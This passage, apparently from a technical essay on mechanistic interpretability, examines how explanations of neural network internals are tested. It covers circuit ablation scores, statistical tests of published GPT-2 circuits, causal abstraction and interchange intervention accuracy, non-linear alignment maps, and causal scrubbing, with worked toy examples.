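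Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they ablated edges than when they ablated nodes. Replacing activations with resampled ones gave lower scores than replacing them with the mean, and the difference was clear for nodes. Scores were also consistently lower when they ablated at every token position than when they followed the positions that the circuit specifies. Depending on the variant, the 87% could rise above 100% or fall below 0%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does. This happened with edge ablation that followed the circuit's token positions, where the median was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues consider that version the closest match to the original hypothesis.

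The score also depended on details that a paper might leave out. It was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence, and it rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations. It also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Dividing the averages gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Averaging the two ratios gives (75% + 500%)/2, or about 288%. Wang and colleagues had divided the averages, and averaging the ratios instead gave their circuit much higher scores. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

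Miller and colleagues argue that asking which ablation gives the true score is an incomplete question. They studied a small transformer compiled with Tracr, a tool that turns RASP programs into weights. At each position in a string, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position numbers, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves these numbers unchanged, so the edge appears unnecessary, but zero ablation destroys them and the model fails. Earlier researchers had included this edge in the correct circuit and then marked down automatic search methods that used resampling. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit as to search for it, all three methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

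They conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. Zero ablation suits someone who wants the circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 predict that a name comes next, while mean ablation suits someone who takes that for granted and wants to know how the model selects the name. This justifies some of the variation but not all of it, since nobody chooses the order of averaging in order to ask a different question about the model.

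### Statistical tests of six circuits

A score such as 87% is also hard to interpret without knowing what other circuits would get. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* compares six published circuits with statistical standards. Two come from Tracr models, where the program determines the correct circuit, and four come from researchers' studies of trained models. Of those four, the indirect-object circuit and a greater-than circuit are in GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The other two are in much smaller transformers. An induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and a docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

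The strictest tests cover three properties:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often, each on 40% to 60% of prompts.
- Independence: after the circuit has been knocked out, the remaining network's scores should have no statistical relation to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than 90% of removals from randomly added paths, which presumably do nothing useful.

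| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring entry is unclear because the paper's main results list the circuit as minimal, but fewer than half of its edges are significant according to an appendix.

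None of the discovered circuits came close to equivalence. The indirect-object circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts, and the other three did so on 3% to 10%. The test counts how often a circuit outscores the model, but not by how much. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt fails completely, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. The induction circuit's pass on independence is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it means only that the test found no relation, and the researchers did not measure how often the test would miss one.

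The minimality failures are easier to interpret. About half of the greater-than circuit's edges and 20% of the indirect-object circuit's could be removed with little effect on the score. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head has a use, because their test allowed other parts of the circuit to be missing, while the newer test removes an edge and leaves the rest of the circuit intact. If the metric is the final answer, a circuit that contains both halves of the XOR network would pass the older test and fail the newer one. Completeness therefore conflicts with the newer kind of minimality whenever a model has redundant parts.

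The discovered circuits did much better when compared with random ones. The researchers drew 100 random circuits at each of several sizes. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits matched the model better than random circuits with 90% of its edges, and the induction and docstring circuits matched it better than random circuits with 30% of its edges. A random circuit of these sizes may fail because it lacks one essential edge, so the comparison is stronger evidence that the published circuits contain the right parts than that they contain nothing else.

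Knocking out the circuit was less informative. Knocking out any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than knocking out an equally large random circuit from the rest of the model. But with resample ablation, knocking out the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This effect disappeared with zero ablation. The researchers warn against relying on knockouts alone.

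### Different prompts, different circuits

Researchers now often find circuits automatically by estimating the importance of every edge and keeping the highest-ranked edges. Wu and colleagues examined why the results vary so much, using GPT-2 and Pythia models on subject-verb agreement, indirect-object and greater-than tasks.

Part of the variation comes from the method used to search for circuits. A widely used method, EAP-IG, estimates an edge's importance from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. It can return a different circuit for a new sample of the same kind of prompts. Wu and colleagues proposed a variant that weights each gradient by how far the activation moves at that step. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts each, the variant's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's.

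Rewording the prompts caused a bigger problem. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written from several templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks, in Pythia-160M, and in models trained to have mostly zero weights.

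If a model uses different mechanisms for different templates, averaging over templates may produce a circuit that mixes several of them, and a good score on one set of templates is weak evidence about others. In one case, patching in a circuit from one prompt to encourage plural verbs on another made the model favour singular verbs instead. Wu and colleagues go further and argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of templates is unlimited. That seems too strong, since an unlimited number of templates could still share a small number of circuits. Their own example had two groups, and nobody has shown how many circuits there are.

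The huge differences between individual prompts worry them less than they worried Miller and colleagues. For one prompt, the score missed its ideal value by 0.27 with a 31-edge circuit but by about 80 with a larger one. They traced such extremes to the denominator of the normalised score, which is the difference between the full model's outputs for the two answers. When that difference is tiny, dividing by it turns a small mismatch into an enormous one, as it did for the second prompt in the averaging example above. Before division, the mismatch tended instead to be larger on prompts where the difference was large. This convincingly explains the outliers, but not why the average score for a fixed circuit changes with the ablation method.

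### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers also use these scores to choose between circuits, so an imperfect score could still be useful if it ranked them correctly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 tasks. Four used published circuits in pretrained language models, including the indirect-object circuit, and the other ten used InterpBench, a set of small models trained to contain known mechanisms.

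The test compared circuits of equal size in pairs. The faithfulness score measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. A second measure was how often the circuit, under resample ablation, gave the same answer as the full model on 100 different prompts. For the greater-than task, any later year counted as correct. A pair was misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score agreed with the full model less often.

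They first made circuits without a search method, by swapping components in and out of the known ones. With resample ablation, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the language-model tasks. They then ran four automatic search methods 30 times per task and compared the circuits that each method returned. The table gives the language-model results, including the average loss in agreement, in percentage points, among misranked pairs.

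| Search method | Misranked, resample score | Average loss | Misranked, zero score | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 | 44.1% | 4.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 | 37.6% | 1.4 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 39.9% | 1.4 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 | 42.9% | 11.8 |

The misranking rates under resampling are high, but most of the losses are small. Geng and colleagues ran each test prompt with three sources of replacement activations, so a loss of one point is roughly three answers out of 300. Some pairs that close will swap places by chance when the prompts change. But in the experiment with swapped components, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs had losses of at least five points under resampling.

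Zero ablation did far more harm. On one InterpBench task, an altered circuit scored higher than the known mechanism in 71.7% of comparisons, even though those altered circuits agreed with the model 61 points less often on average. The measure of agreement always used resampling, so the zero-ablation results partly repeat Miller and colleagues' finding that different ablations test different things. But a 61-point gap makes an altered circuit a poor choice by any reasonable standard.

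Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replaced activations. The circuit's components still receive input from outside the circuit, and the ablation makes that input unlike what they normally receive. A circuit may then score well because it still works on this unusual input. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs that stayed misranked on new prompts and restored some of the original activations outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough.

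This supports Geng and colleagues' explanation, but 96 out of 100 is weaker evidence than it looks, because they tried up to 50 restorations per pair and needed only one to work, and correct rankings might be just as easy to reverse. The restored activations can also give a circuit information that it would not have computed. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that agreement in answers does not identify the mechanism. They call a circuit "better" if it behaves more like the model under resampling, but it may not be the circuit the model uses.

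### What a good score establishes

Despite these problems, a high score is informative when a circuit is small. It shows that the chosen components, given the replacement values, are enough to reproduce most of the measured behaviour on prompts like those tested. With mean or resample ablation, it also shows that the circuit can do this without prompt-specific information from the ablated parts. Random circuits rarely score this high, so the researcher has found one part of the network that can do the task. Other parts may be able to do it too, as the backup heads in GPT-2 show.

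The score doesn't measure whether the descriptions attached to the components are correct. If a four-number network runs the chain, a circuit containing the whole network scores 100%, even if the researcher describes it as the tree. The test runs the network's components without using the researcher's description of them, so calling a head a "name mover" cannot change the circuit's score.

Wang and colleagues had to check their descriptions separately. They simulated what each name-mover head would write if it attended only to a given name, and that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also reasoned that a model that finds the answer by ruling out repeated names should struggle if both names occur twice. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the share of prompts on which GPT-2 preferred the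 wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit, but the result, unlike the 87%, is evidence about what the heads compute.

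## Causal abstraction: when a high-level program is true of a network

To test an explanation by causal abstraction, the researcher writes it as a program, changes a value in the program, makes the matching change in the network, and checks whether the two still agree. The explanation is therefore part of the test, which is not true of an ablation score. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) offers this theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The theory grew out of work on when a coarse causal description of a complicated system, such as the weather, is consistent with a detailed one.

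### The definition

The theory treats both the program and the network as causal models. A causal model has variables, a range of possible values for each, and a rule that computes each variable from others. The network is the low-level model L, and its variables are the inputs, the neurons' activations and the outputs. The program is the high-level model H, and its variables are the quantities named in it. The tree has seven variables: the four inputs, max(a, b), max(c, d) and the output.

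Lᵢ denotes the network with intervention i in place, and Solve(Lᵢ) denotes the values that all its variables then take. Choosing an input also counts as an intervention.

The alignment map assigns each high-level variable X a separate group of low-level variables and ignores any left over. It also gives each X a function π that translates the group's activations into a value of X. Together, these functions translate a complete state of the network into a state of the program, and we call this translation τ. They also translate interventions, as long as the intervention sets whole groups. Setting a group to certain activations becomes setting X to the value π gives for those activations, and we call this translation ω.

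H is a causal abstraction of L under this alignment if

τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the program. Both routes must end in the same state, so the program has to get its intermediate values right as well as its output.

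### Testing the tree on a network that runs the chain

In the earlier test of the tree, the network runs the chain. The researcher correctly aligns the tree's max(a, b) with the chain's first step, but aligns the tree's max(c, d) with the second step, which holds max(a, b, c).

In an interchange intervention, the base is the input on which we run both models, and the source is the input that supplies the copied value. Here the base is (1, 5, 2, 3), the source is (9, 0, 4, 4), and we swap the variable that the researcher calls max(c, d).

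| | Tree | Network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value copied from the source | max(4, 4) = 4 | max(9, 0, 4) = 9 |
| Value it meets in the base run | max(1, 5) = 5 | d = 3 |
| Output after the swap | max(5, 4) = 5 | max(9, 3) = 9 |

The tree predicts 5 but the network returns 9, so the tree is not a causal abstraction of the network under this alignment.

In practice, researchers run many swaps and report how often the outputs match. They call this share the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For n pairs of a base input b and a source input s,

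IIA = (1/n) Σₖ 1[ L(bₖ; X ← sₖ) = H(bₖ; X ← sₖ) ]

Here L(b; X ← s) is the network's output on b after we give X's group of neurons the activations they have on s, and H(b; X ← s) is the program's output after the same swap. The bracket is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise. If each base is its own source, the swaps change nothing and the formula gives ordinary accuracy.

For whole numbers from 0 to 9, there are 100 million pairs of base and source. Swapping max(c, d) gives the same output in the tree and the network for 33.7% of them, which is poor because two unrelated inputs have the same maximum 22.6% of the time. Swapping max(a, b) gives the same output for 100%. If a researcher tested both variables equally often and reported only the average, 66.9%, readers couldn't tell that max(a, b) is in the right place and max(c, d) is not.

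IIA is also more lenient than the definition because it compares only outputs, but it is still stricter than ordinary testing. A network can have perfect accuracy on its task and imperfect IIA, according to an introductory post by the Stanford AI Lab.

A failed swap may mean only that the researcher tested the wrong part of the network. According to the Stanford post, a large network has an astronomical number of possible alignments, so researchers use methods that take less compute to choose which to test. They can also avoid the search by training the network to pass the swap tests. The training set then includes swaps as well as ordinary inputs, with the program's answers as the labels.

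### From neurons to program variables

Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment can be broken into three steps: ignoring some variables, merging groups of variables, and merging values that the program doesn't need to distinguish. They illustrate the steps with a network that returns the larger of two positive numbers:

Y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

output = (Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃)/2

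This is the symmetric formula for the maximum, written for positive inputs. Dropping Y₃ lets the output read x₁ + x₂ directly. Y₁ and Y₂ are then merged into one variable, Y\*, which is reduced to a yes-or-no value that records whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The resulting program compares the two numbers and copies the larger one.

The program is right on every input, but its last step violates the definition if we may intervene on Y\*. If we run the network on 3 and 7 but copy in Y₁ = 4 and Y₂ = 0 from a run on 9 and 5, it returns (4 + 0 + 10)/2 = 7. In the program, the copied value means that the first number is larger, so it returns 3. The results differ because the network uses the size of the difference between the inputs, which the yes-or-no value doesn't record. Geiger and colleagues present each step as an abstraction, but this one holds only if interventions on Y\* are not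 allowed. Keeping |x₁ − x₂| as the value of Y\* would fix this.

Their main example does pass. The task is to decide whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that both contain matching shapes or neither does. The program checks each pair for a match, then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues set a network's weights by hand and aligned each pair's result with four neurons in the first hidden layer. Three possible shapes give 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of base and source inputs when swapping one result and 531,441 when swapping both. They checked by computer that the condition holds for all of them.

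In a trained network, a variable may be spread across several neurons. Suppose one neuron holds the sum of max(a, b) and max(c, d) and another holds their difference. If the two maxima are 7 and 5, the neurons hold 12 and 2, and half their sum gives the 7. Distributed alignment search looks for such combinations by learning a rotation of a layer's activations. The researcher rotates the activations, swaps some of the new coordinates, and rotates back. With a suitable rotation, the program for comparing pairs is also an abstraction of a network trained on that task.

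### Other methods in the same terms

Geiger and colleagues argue that many other interpretability methods are special cases of causal abstraction, each with its own high-level model. That model is often very small.

| Method | High-level model | What the model leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing outputs | Input and output | Everything in between |
| Causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect passes through a component | Input, component and output | What the component's activations mean |
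| Ablating everything outside a circuit | Input, output and a switch for the ablation | What the circuit's parts compute |
| Interchange interventions on a stated program | The program's own variables | Whatever the program ignores |

In the ablation test of the indirect-object circuit, the high-level model has no variable for a name or for whether that name occurs twice. According to Geiger and colleagues, the same small model also describes causal scrubbing, which resamples activations that are equivalent under a hypothesis.

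The framework also shows why controlling a network differs from understanding it. Adding a fixed vector to a language model's activations can steer it, but this may work by pushing the activations to values that no input would produce. Interchange interventions copy values the network produces on actual inputs, so they are better evidence about how it normally reaches its answers.

The definition is all or nothing, but it has graded versions. To get one, a researcher chooses how to measure the mismatch between two states, how often to try each intervention, and how to summarise the results. IIA scores each intervention by whether the outputs match and takes the average. A researcher worried about rare failures could use the worst case instead. Geiger and colleagues leave these choices to the user because some inputs may need a perfectly faithful explanation for safety reasons, while others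 matter less. The theory also doesn't specify how much mismatch to accept.

### Abstractions that explain nothing

Every circuit is a causal abstraction of itself. If we use the circuit as its own high-level program and align each neuron with itself, the two routes in the definition are the same calculation, so IIA is 100% but we learn nothing. At the other extreme, a complete lookup table also passes, because it has no intermediate variables to test.

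So the definition requires a program to be consistent with the network, but not to be simpler than the network or useful. Filan's demand for primitives that people can understand has to be added separately. A useful program names some intermediate steps, which the network might turn out not to match, and leaves out enough detail for a person to follow it.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction for this kind of reason. They also regard successful alignment as necessary but not sufficient for saying that a network implements an algorithm. Their method tests only whether two networks share an interpretation, without stating what the interpretation is. They generate variants of each network that should work the same way, then test whether internal activations are as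 similar across the two sets of variants as within them.

They tried this on transformers that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They used six hand-written programs, with 100 networks for each, and all reached at least 96% accuracy. Four programs sort the numbers and two count them. On a scale where 1 means the method can't distinguish two programs, the sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting programs. This is encouraging, because the networks' outputs would hardly have separated the programs. It also suggests that "the same algorithm" is a matter of degree, since two ways of sorting are alike at one level and different at another.

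### A second alignment for the tree

The tree failed on the chain network when we aligned max(c, d) with the second step. In the wiring described earlier, four neurons in the first hidden layer carry c and d forward unchanged. We can instead align max(c, d) with those four neurons and define π to return the larger of the two numbers they carry.

Now repeat the swap with base (1, 5, 2, 3) and source (9, 0, 4, 4). It copies c = 4 and d = 4 into the base run. The network compares 5 with 4, and then 5 with 4 again, and returns 5. The tree also predicts 5. This works for every base and every source, because

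max(max(max(a, b), c), d) = max(max(a, b), max(c, d)).

So the tree is an exact causal abstraction of a network that was built to run the chain.

No single place in the network holds the value max(c, d). The researcher's function π computes it. Under this alignment, the tree correctly shows that c and d affect the later layers only through the larger of the two. But it is wrong as a description of the mechanism, because the network doesn't compute that value. The definition doesn't require the value to be a weighted sum of activations. Such a requirement would exclude this alignment, because no weighted sum of those four neurons' activations equals max(c, d).

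### When the alignment map can be anything

In the second alignment, the map did one small comparison that the network did not. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask how much a map could do if it had no limits. They let the researcher apply any invertible function φ to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and then undo φ. The rotations in distributed alignment search are a simple case. They prove that any program that solves a network's task is then a causal abstraction of the network, as long as the values copied in come from runs on actual inputs. The theorem has five assumptions:

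1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some set of activations that makes the network strictly prefer it.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the program's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate per layer left over.
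5. The network solves the task.

The proof constructs φ as a codebook. φ gives each set of activations that occurs without a swap in that layer a code in which any single coordinate identifies the whole set. This is possible because only countably many such sets occur, while there are uncountably many real numbers. After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source run and the leftover coordinate identifies the base run, which together determine the program's answer. The inverse of φ then maps this mixed code to unused activations for which the network already gives that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and because the network is continuous, there are uncountably many.

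For the tree and our usual swap, such a map would look up "base (1, 5, 2, 3), source (9, 0, 4, 4)" and insert activations that make the network output 5. The test would succeed, but the codebook would contain the tree's calculation, and the network would only turn the inserted activations into an answer.

The second assumption is important here, and our chain network violates it. Its second hidden layer holds three values: max(a, b), how far c exceeds max(a, b) (0 if it doesn't), and d. The inputs (9, 0, 4, 3) and (9, 0, 1, 3) both produce 9, 0 and 3 there, so the layer can't distinguish them. But max(c, d) is 4 for the first input and 3 for the second. If we use each as the source for the base (1, 2, 0, 0), the tree predicts 4 after the first swap and 3 after the second, while the network must return the same answer both times, whatever φ we choose. So even with unlimited maps, causal abstraction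 can show that a layer does not hold a variable, provided the network has discarded the information.

Transformers may rarely discard anything in this strict sense. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights and exact arithmetic almost surely keeps all its inputs distinct at every layer. But the proof counts two inputs as distinct even if their activations differ only in the twentieth decimal place, a difference that a real computer would round away. The theorem is therefore more useful for understanding the definition than for predicting what a researcher could find in a working model.

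### Fitting flexible maps to trained and untrained networks

A map can exist even if no one can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of three types and compared them. Identity maps swap individual neurons, linear maps are rotations, and non-linear maps are made from small invertible neural networks.

One experiment used a three-layer MLP that was more than 99% accurate on the pair-comparison task, with lists of four numbers instead of shapes. With linear maps, IIA for the program that checks both pairs fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the two results are easiest to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps reached more than 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

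A different program for the same task, whose only intermediate step copies the first list, stayed near 50% with every kind of map, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small, since the information seemed to be present. They therefore failed to align every program in practice, although the theorem implies that a suitable map exists.

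The other experiment used the indirect-object task on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed program has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and picks the answer accordingly. Only the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size.

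This result is the most damaging because an untrained model's random weights contain no learned mechanism for finding indirect objects, so the map must have supplied the ability. An untrained model also can't do the task, so it doesn't meet the theorem's fifth assumption. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training. The linear map's scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

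### Restricting the map and testing it on new inputs

One obvious response is to allow only linear maps. The Pythia results support this, because the linear scores rose as the model learned. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so a rotation can apparently do some of the task itself.

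Geiger and colleagues oppose building linearity into the theory, citing small recurrent networks that seem to store information in a non-linear way. A linear test would wrongly reject a correct explanation of such a network. Linearity also does not exclude the second alignment for the tree, which swaps four neurons without rotating them. To exclude it, we would also have to limit how many coordinates a variable may occupy, or how π may read them. If we choose such restrictions in advance, a high IIA is meaningful evidence for the program. A low IIA could still mean either that the program is wrong or that the network stores its variables in a form the map can't capture.

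Another response is to require the map to work on new inputs. The codebook in the proof has no rule for inputs it doesn't list, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. When they trained a map for the indirect-object task on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low, which is good evidence that the map had memorised facts about particular names.

But the test inputs have to differ in kind from the ones used to fit the map. Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on held-out examples throughout, including the score of over 80% on the untrained MLP, but those examples were of the same kind as the ones used for fitting. Even a much harder test would detect only memorisation. A non-linear map could learn a general rule for whether two lists are equal, and it would then pass the test on any new lists while still doing the computation attributed to the network.

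It therefore helps to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network, which shows how much the map can achieve by itself. By this standard, the non-linear map's near-perfect score on the trained 410-million-parameter model is not evidence of a learned mechanism, because the untrained model scored just as well. The linear map's score improved during training, which is some evidence of one. Researchers had a similar argument about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations, and some used comparable controls. They never agreed on how complex a probe should be, and Sutter and colleagues expect the choice of alignment map to remain a case-by-case decision too.

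## Causal scrubbing: swapping activations that an explanation treats as equivalent

A flexible alignment map can do part of the calculation that a researcher attributes to the network. Causal scrubbing avoids this problem because it doesn't need a map from activations to a program's values. The researcher specifies only which inputs a part of the network treats alike, and the test swaps that part's activations between those inputs. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

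*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a series of posts by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced the method. Before then, researchers had mostly designed a new test for each explanation. The team wanted one procedure that derives the test from the explanation.

### What a hypothesis contains

The behaviour to explain is the average of some function f over a dataset D. Usually f is the network's loss, a measure of prediction error that is near zero for confident right answers and large for confident wrong ones. A hypothesis about this behaviour has three parts:

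- G is a graph of the network's computation, including the calculation of the loss. The researcher may split or merge components, provided that G still gives f(x) for every x in D.
- I is a smaller graph, the interpretation. Each of its nodes computes a feature of the input, such as whether the first number is greater than 3.
- c links each node of I to a different node of G. Every arrow in I must also exist between the matching nodes of G.

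A hypothesis permits two kinds of swap. If it includes a component, we can replace that component's activation with the one it has on any input with the same value of the feature the hypothesis assigns to it. If the hypothesis leaves a component out, we can use its activation on any input. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as it can in every run.

Only the grouping of inputs determines which swaps are permitted, so replacing "greater than 3" with "not greater than 3" would leave every permitted swap the same.

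### From the output back to the inputs

The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards:

1. Pick a reference input at random from D.
2. For each component that feeds the output and is in the hypothesis, pick a random input that agrees with the reference on that component's feature.
3. Treat the new input as the reference for that component, and repeat the process for whatever feeds it, until every path reaches the inputs.
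4. At each node, pick one more input at random, and use it for everything that feeds the node but is not in the hypothesis.
5. Calculate forwards from all these inputs and record f.

The average of f over many such runs is the scrubbed expectation. The closer it is to the average over ordinary runs, the better the hypothesis scores.

We can follow one run by hand with the formula max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 9. Suppose we hypothesize that the neuron's value is the amount by which b exceeds a, or 0 if it doesn't, and that the output adds a to this value. The reference input is (3, 7), so the correct output is 7.

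The output reads a directly, so we need an input with a = 3, say (3, 1). It also reads the neuron, which is 4 on the reference, so we pick another input that gives 4, say (2, 6). The input (2, 6) becomes the reference for the neuron, which reads a and b, so we take a = 2 from (2, 0) and b = 6 from (9, 6). The neuron computes ReLU(6 − 2) = 4, and the output is 3 + 4 = 7, which is still correct.

In this run, a is 3 on the direct path and 2 on the path through the neuron. An ordinary run has only one value of a, so the algorithm treats the network as a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. Replacing an activation then means feeding a different input to the branch that computes it.

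Now suppose the hypothesis is that the neuron carries only whether b is larger than a. We may then replace the neuron's activation on the reference input (3, 7) with its activation on (0, 9), and the output becomes 3 + 9 = 12. The table compares four hypotheses over all possible inputs. Scores are scaled so that the original network gets 100% and answers shuffled at random among the inputs, which are right 13.3% of the time, get 0%.

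| Hypothesis | Right answers | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The neuron carries the amount by which b exceeds a | 100% | 100% |
| The neuron carries only whether b is larger | 61.3% | 55% |
| The neuron doesn't matter | 33.1% | 23% |
| The whole network returns the maximum | 100% | 100% |

The last hypothesis has a single node for the entire network, so the only swaps are between inputs with the same maximum. It passes perfectly but doesn't explain how the network works.

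Leaving the neuron out of the explanation is the same as resample ablation. Redwood Research prefers this to zero or mean ablation because it takes "this component doesn't matter" to mean that the component carries no relevant information about the current input. The network might still need the component's activations to stay in their usual range, and a random activation stays in that range while removing the information.

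*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer draft of the work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, gives an example in which the choice between zero ablation and resampling changes the conclusion. Suppose a network normally uses one module but has a backup that takes over when that module outputs zero. Zero ablation would trigger the backup and make the first module look useless, while resampling would show that disrupting the module hurts the network's performance.

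All the omitted components that feed the same node share one random input. If each had its own, the result would depend on whether the researcher had drawn an attention layer as one component or as eight heads.

### Balanced parentheses

The team first tried the method on a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer, trained to decide whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. On the random strings used for the test, the model was 99.99% accurate, with a loss of 0.0003.

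Earlier work had suggested that the network reads the string from right to left and tracks the proportion of open parentheses so far. A string is balanced if this proportion is one half for the whole string (the count test) and never exceeds one half along the way (the horizon test). For "(())", the proportions from right to left are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2, so both tests pass. For "())(", the count test passes, but the horizon test fails at the first character read because it is an open parenthesis.

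In the first hypothesis, two heads carry the result of the count test, a third carries the result of the horizon test, and nothing else matters at the final step. This hypothesis scored 88%. But the two count heads also react to strings that begin with a closing parenthesis, even when the numbers of open and closing parentheses are equal. Adding a check for whether the string begins with a closing parenthesis to their feature raised the score to 93%.

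Chan and colleagues then made the hypothesis more specific by saying where the heads get their information.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Score | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count test and horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Count heads also check the first parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, plus the source of the count heads' information | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| Second row, plus a horizon test at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
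| The same, with corrected proportions | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Everything combined | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The position-by-position version did badly because the horizon head reacts to a sign of imbalance anywhere in the string. The algorithm sampled up to 40 separate inputs for this head, so at least one was likely to carry such a sign despite passing the test at its position. One cause was that an early head, which computes the proportions, also attends somewhat to characters further left. Correcting the proportions for this recovered about half of the lost score. The final hypothesis combined activations from as many as 51 inputs in a single run.

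These percentages make the hypotheses look better than they are. The zero point is the loss when the network's answers are shuffled among the strings. That loss is high, at 4.30, because the network is very confident and many of the shuffled answers are wrong. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so always giving "balanced" a 26% chance, without looking at the string, would produce a loss of about 0.57, or 87% on this scale. The combined hypothesis does worse, with a loss of 1.22, although its accuracy of 82% beats the 74% from always answering "unbalanced". Chan and colleagues chose this baseline because they wanted to explain the network's particular guesses, and they warn that the percentage means little as a fraction. It is more useful for comparing hypotheses than for judging one alone.

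### Induction in a small language model

The other case study concerns induction. The model splits "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". If the name has already appeared in a text, "ley" is a good prediction after a later "urs". In the standard account, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it. An induction head in the second layer uses this information to find the token that followed the earlier "urs", and copies that token to the output.

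*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a companion post, tests this account on a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. The team used web text, keeping only prompts that end in a token after which induction often helps. The model's loss was 0.160 and rose to 0.213 when the outputs of the two induction heads came from unrelated text. A hypothesis's score in this experiment is the share of that 0.053 gap it recovers.

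An induction head compares its query with the keys to choose which value to copy. The first hypothesis was that the query and the value depend only on the token at their own position, and that the key depends only on the previous token, through the first-layer head. The team tested each claim separately and then all three together.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
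| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replace that exemption with a claim about three of the heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard account failed partly because first-layer heads also attend to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way that the induction heads can use. Matching more than one token also helped, presumably because a longer match makes the prediction more reliable.

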